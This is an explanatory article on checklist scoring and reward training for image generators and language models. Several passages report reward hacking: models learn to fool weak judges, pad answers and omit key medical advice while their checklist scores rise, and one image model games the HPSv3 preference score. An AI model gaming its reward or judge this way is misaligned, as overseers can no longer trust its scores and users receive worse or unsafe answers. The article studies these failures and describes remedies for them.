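
Recraft V4 is fourth in faithfulness but only 29th on the leaderboard, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 is 14 places higher on the leaderboard even though its images are much less faithful. Ban and colleagues conclude that popularity is a weak guide to faithfulness, but the results are a little more mixed. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.64 across all 11 generators, because the same three lead both and Ideogram comes last on both. The leaderboard doesn't help to identify the more faithful of the seven in between, where the correlation is about −0.4.

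Ban and colleagues think voters sometimes put beauty before the details of the prompt. Prompt length probably matters too, since the test's prompts are about four times as long as a typical leaderboard prompt. On a short prompt, most good generators get the details right, so voters have little except appearance to judge by.

A high holistic rating doesn't show that an image generator will follow a long prompt. But holistic ratings do reflect how good a picture looks, which the checklist can't measure, and a user who gets every detail in an ugly picture may still be disappointed.

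### Training image generators on one kind of score

The same conflict appears when developers use these scores for training. Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium several times, with a different reward each time. One reward was HPSv3, a model trained on about a million human comparisons to predict which images people prefer. After 1,000 steps, the generator's HPSv3 score had risen by 33%, but its faithfulness had fallen by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 8% but improved neither of the two preference scores they tracked.

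The 14% is the worst case, and training with a preference reward alone doesn't reliably damage faithfulness, though it is a poor way to improve it. Ban and colleagues ran eight such trainings on two generators, and in five of them faithfulness on the hard prompts ended slightly above where it started. Even HPSv3 raised it with the second generator, FLUX.1-dev, from 0.446 to 0.468.

The HPSv3 run on Stable Diffusion also failed when judged by preference. Gemini 3 Flash compared the trained generator's images with the untrained generator's on both quality and faithfulness, and the trained generator won only 32.9% of the time. It had evidently learned what HPSv3 rewards rather than how to make better pictures, so gaming isn't limited to checklists.

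Combining the two kinds of reward worked best. Ban and colleagues paired the checklist with PickScore, another preference model, and rescaled each reward separately so that neither dominated. Faithfulness on the hard prompts rose from 0.328 to 0.405 for Stable Diffusion and from 0.446 to 0.529 for FLUX. People comparing the Stable Diffusion images preferred the combined version to the untrained generator 55.9% of the time, and to the one trained on PickScore alone 56.2% of the time. These margins are modest, but they come from human judgments rather than the scores used in training.

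The team also tried replacing PickScore with a second checklist about beauty, which asked, for example, whether the colours were harmonious. It did slightly worse, winning 48.3% of comparisons against the combined version, and needed about ten times the computation. Checklist questions seem to work well for what a user has specified, while beauty is easier to learn from people's choices.

### Requirements that nobody states

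Many requirements never appear in the request. A user who asks for a function assumes it will run, and a company that asks for an invitation assumes it will include the arrival time. Surge AI's ComplexConstraints deliberately includes checks for these unstated requirements, but an expert has to think of each one.

MultiCodeIF has a category of "implicit" constraints, which require code to fit the code around it, imitate an example or suit a situation such as a programming contest. According to the paper's abstract, models met fewer than 40% of implicit or abstract constraints. In the detailed results, only code quality is below 40%, averaging 33.0% across six models. The same models met 71.3% of the constraints about surrounding code and 58.8% of those about examples.

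Models are therefore fairly good at following a pattern they can see, and much worse at meeting a general demand such as readable code. But even these requests mention the example or the desired quality, so the test measures whether a model can work out what a stated demand involves. No such test can measure whether a model meets a requirement that neither the user nor the person who wrote the list thought of.

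A list of checks can cover everything the user said and still miss something the user wanted. People can compare the list with the written request, but they have no text that records everything the user wanted. The gaps usually become visible only when someone sees a response that passes every check but still isn't what the user wanted.

### Additions that no question asks about

Checklists also mostly miss additions that the user didn't ask for. Ban and colleagues rule out questions about anything the prompt neither mentions nor implies, to prevent invented constraints. But if a user asks for three red cups on a wooden table and the image also contains a large green parrot, the answer to every question can still be "yes".

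*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how extra content affects checklist scores in medicine. Before any training, the researchers edited a small model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the score changed. Rewording alone raised the score by about one point.

| Edit to the answer | Verdicts summed | Grouped, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
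| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

When item scores were summed in the usual way, a model could delete the most important advice, mention a medical term and end up with a much higher score. Recommending a dangerous test did not lower the score because no item on the list forbade it.

The second column shows the researchers' remedy. They sorted the items into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every item in it. They ended each group with a failure clause, a sentence naming something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. After training, answers scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria with failure clauses and 34.5 without them, a difference small enough to be chance. The clauses also cover only harms that someone has foreseen.

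Even correct and relevant additions can be a problem. Adding material that no item required raised the summed score by 22.7 points in medicine and 10.8 in science, presumably because some of it happened to satisfy other items. It also made the answers markedly more redundant in all four fields tested. A holistic reader can penalise the parrot or the needless test without having predicted it, though a judge biased towards long answers may reward the padding.

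### What models gain from training on checklists

Training on checklists does bring real gains, as Gunjal and colleagues (2025) found in medicine and He and colleagues (2025) found in instruction following. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate versions of Qwen3-4B for writing, dialogue, medicine and science. When the reward was the ordinary sum of the checklist verdicts, their average over seven benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 45.6. Some of these benchmarks use checklists, which favours such training, but the score on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, also rose from 41.1 to 44.7. The score on MedQA, a medical exam, fell from 65.2 to 62.6.

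The effect on the answers themselves varied greatly by field. The table shows how training changed a score for how appropriate the answers were, and how often two judges preferred the untrained model when they saw no checklist:

| Field | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
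| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Training on a checklist clearly succeeded in writing by every measure, but it clearly failed in medicine, even though the score on the kind of checklist used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. More than half of the decline in medicine came in the first 50 of 300 training steps. A version trained to write 42% less did hardly any better on the physicians' criteria, so length alone wasn't the cause. The researchers have no firm explanation for the success in writing, so it is hard to predict which other fields would resemble writing.

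### Fooling the judge and exploiting the list

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can game a checklist. It can learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly passes, or it can meet every item while getting worse at things the list doesn't mention.

To measure the first, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS 120B. At regular intervals, they took the items that the training judge had just begun to pass and asked three leading models whether the answers met them. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. So late in training with the weak judge, the model was mostly learning how to pass that judge.

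In 36% of the false passes, the answer met only part of an item. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never said, and in 29% it accepted a loose match. The mix was almost the same for both judges, so a better judge makes the same kinds of errors, only less often. He et al. had encountered the problem in 2025, when models learned to fool the judge by adding wordy evaluations of their own answers. They added checklist items to guard against this.

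A better judge reduces the second kind of gaming much less than the first. After a model was trained in medicine with the strong judge, the three leading models still preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained version's largest loss was in conciseness, at 2.9 points on a seven-point scale.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the lists, where items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight and items that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of satisfied items rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. It is plausible that the imbalance caused the decline, since a writer can list the facts an answer should contain far more easily than all the ways it could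 mislead or ramble. These figures don't prove it, though, and all the judges were models. Adding more prohibitions would probably help, up to a point.

Other remedies change the training or the list. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a different random part of the checklist at each training step. It also tracks the scores of a second, stronger judge. If the first judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, that is a sign of gaming, because a first judge that was always a little too generous would only raise every score by a similar amount. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for weaknesses in the list and repairs them before training starts.

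Supporters of decomposed verification can fairly say that some of these failures came from poor checklists, weak judges or simple adding-up of scores, all of which they can improve. But once a model has trained on one kind of checklist, a rising score on that kind doesn't prove that its answers are better. Developers also need criteria kept out of training, such as the physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and readers who judge the answers without a checklist.
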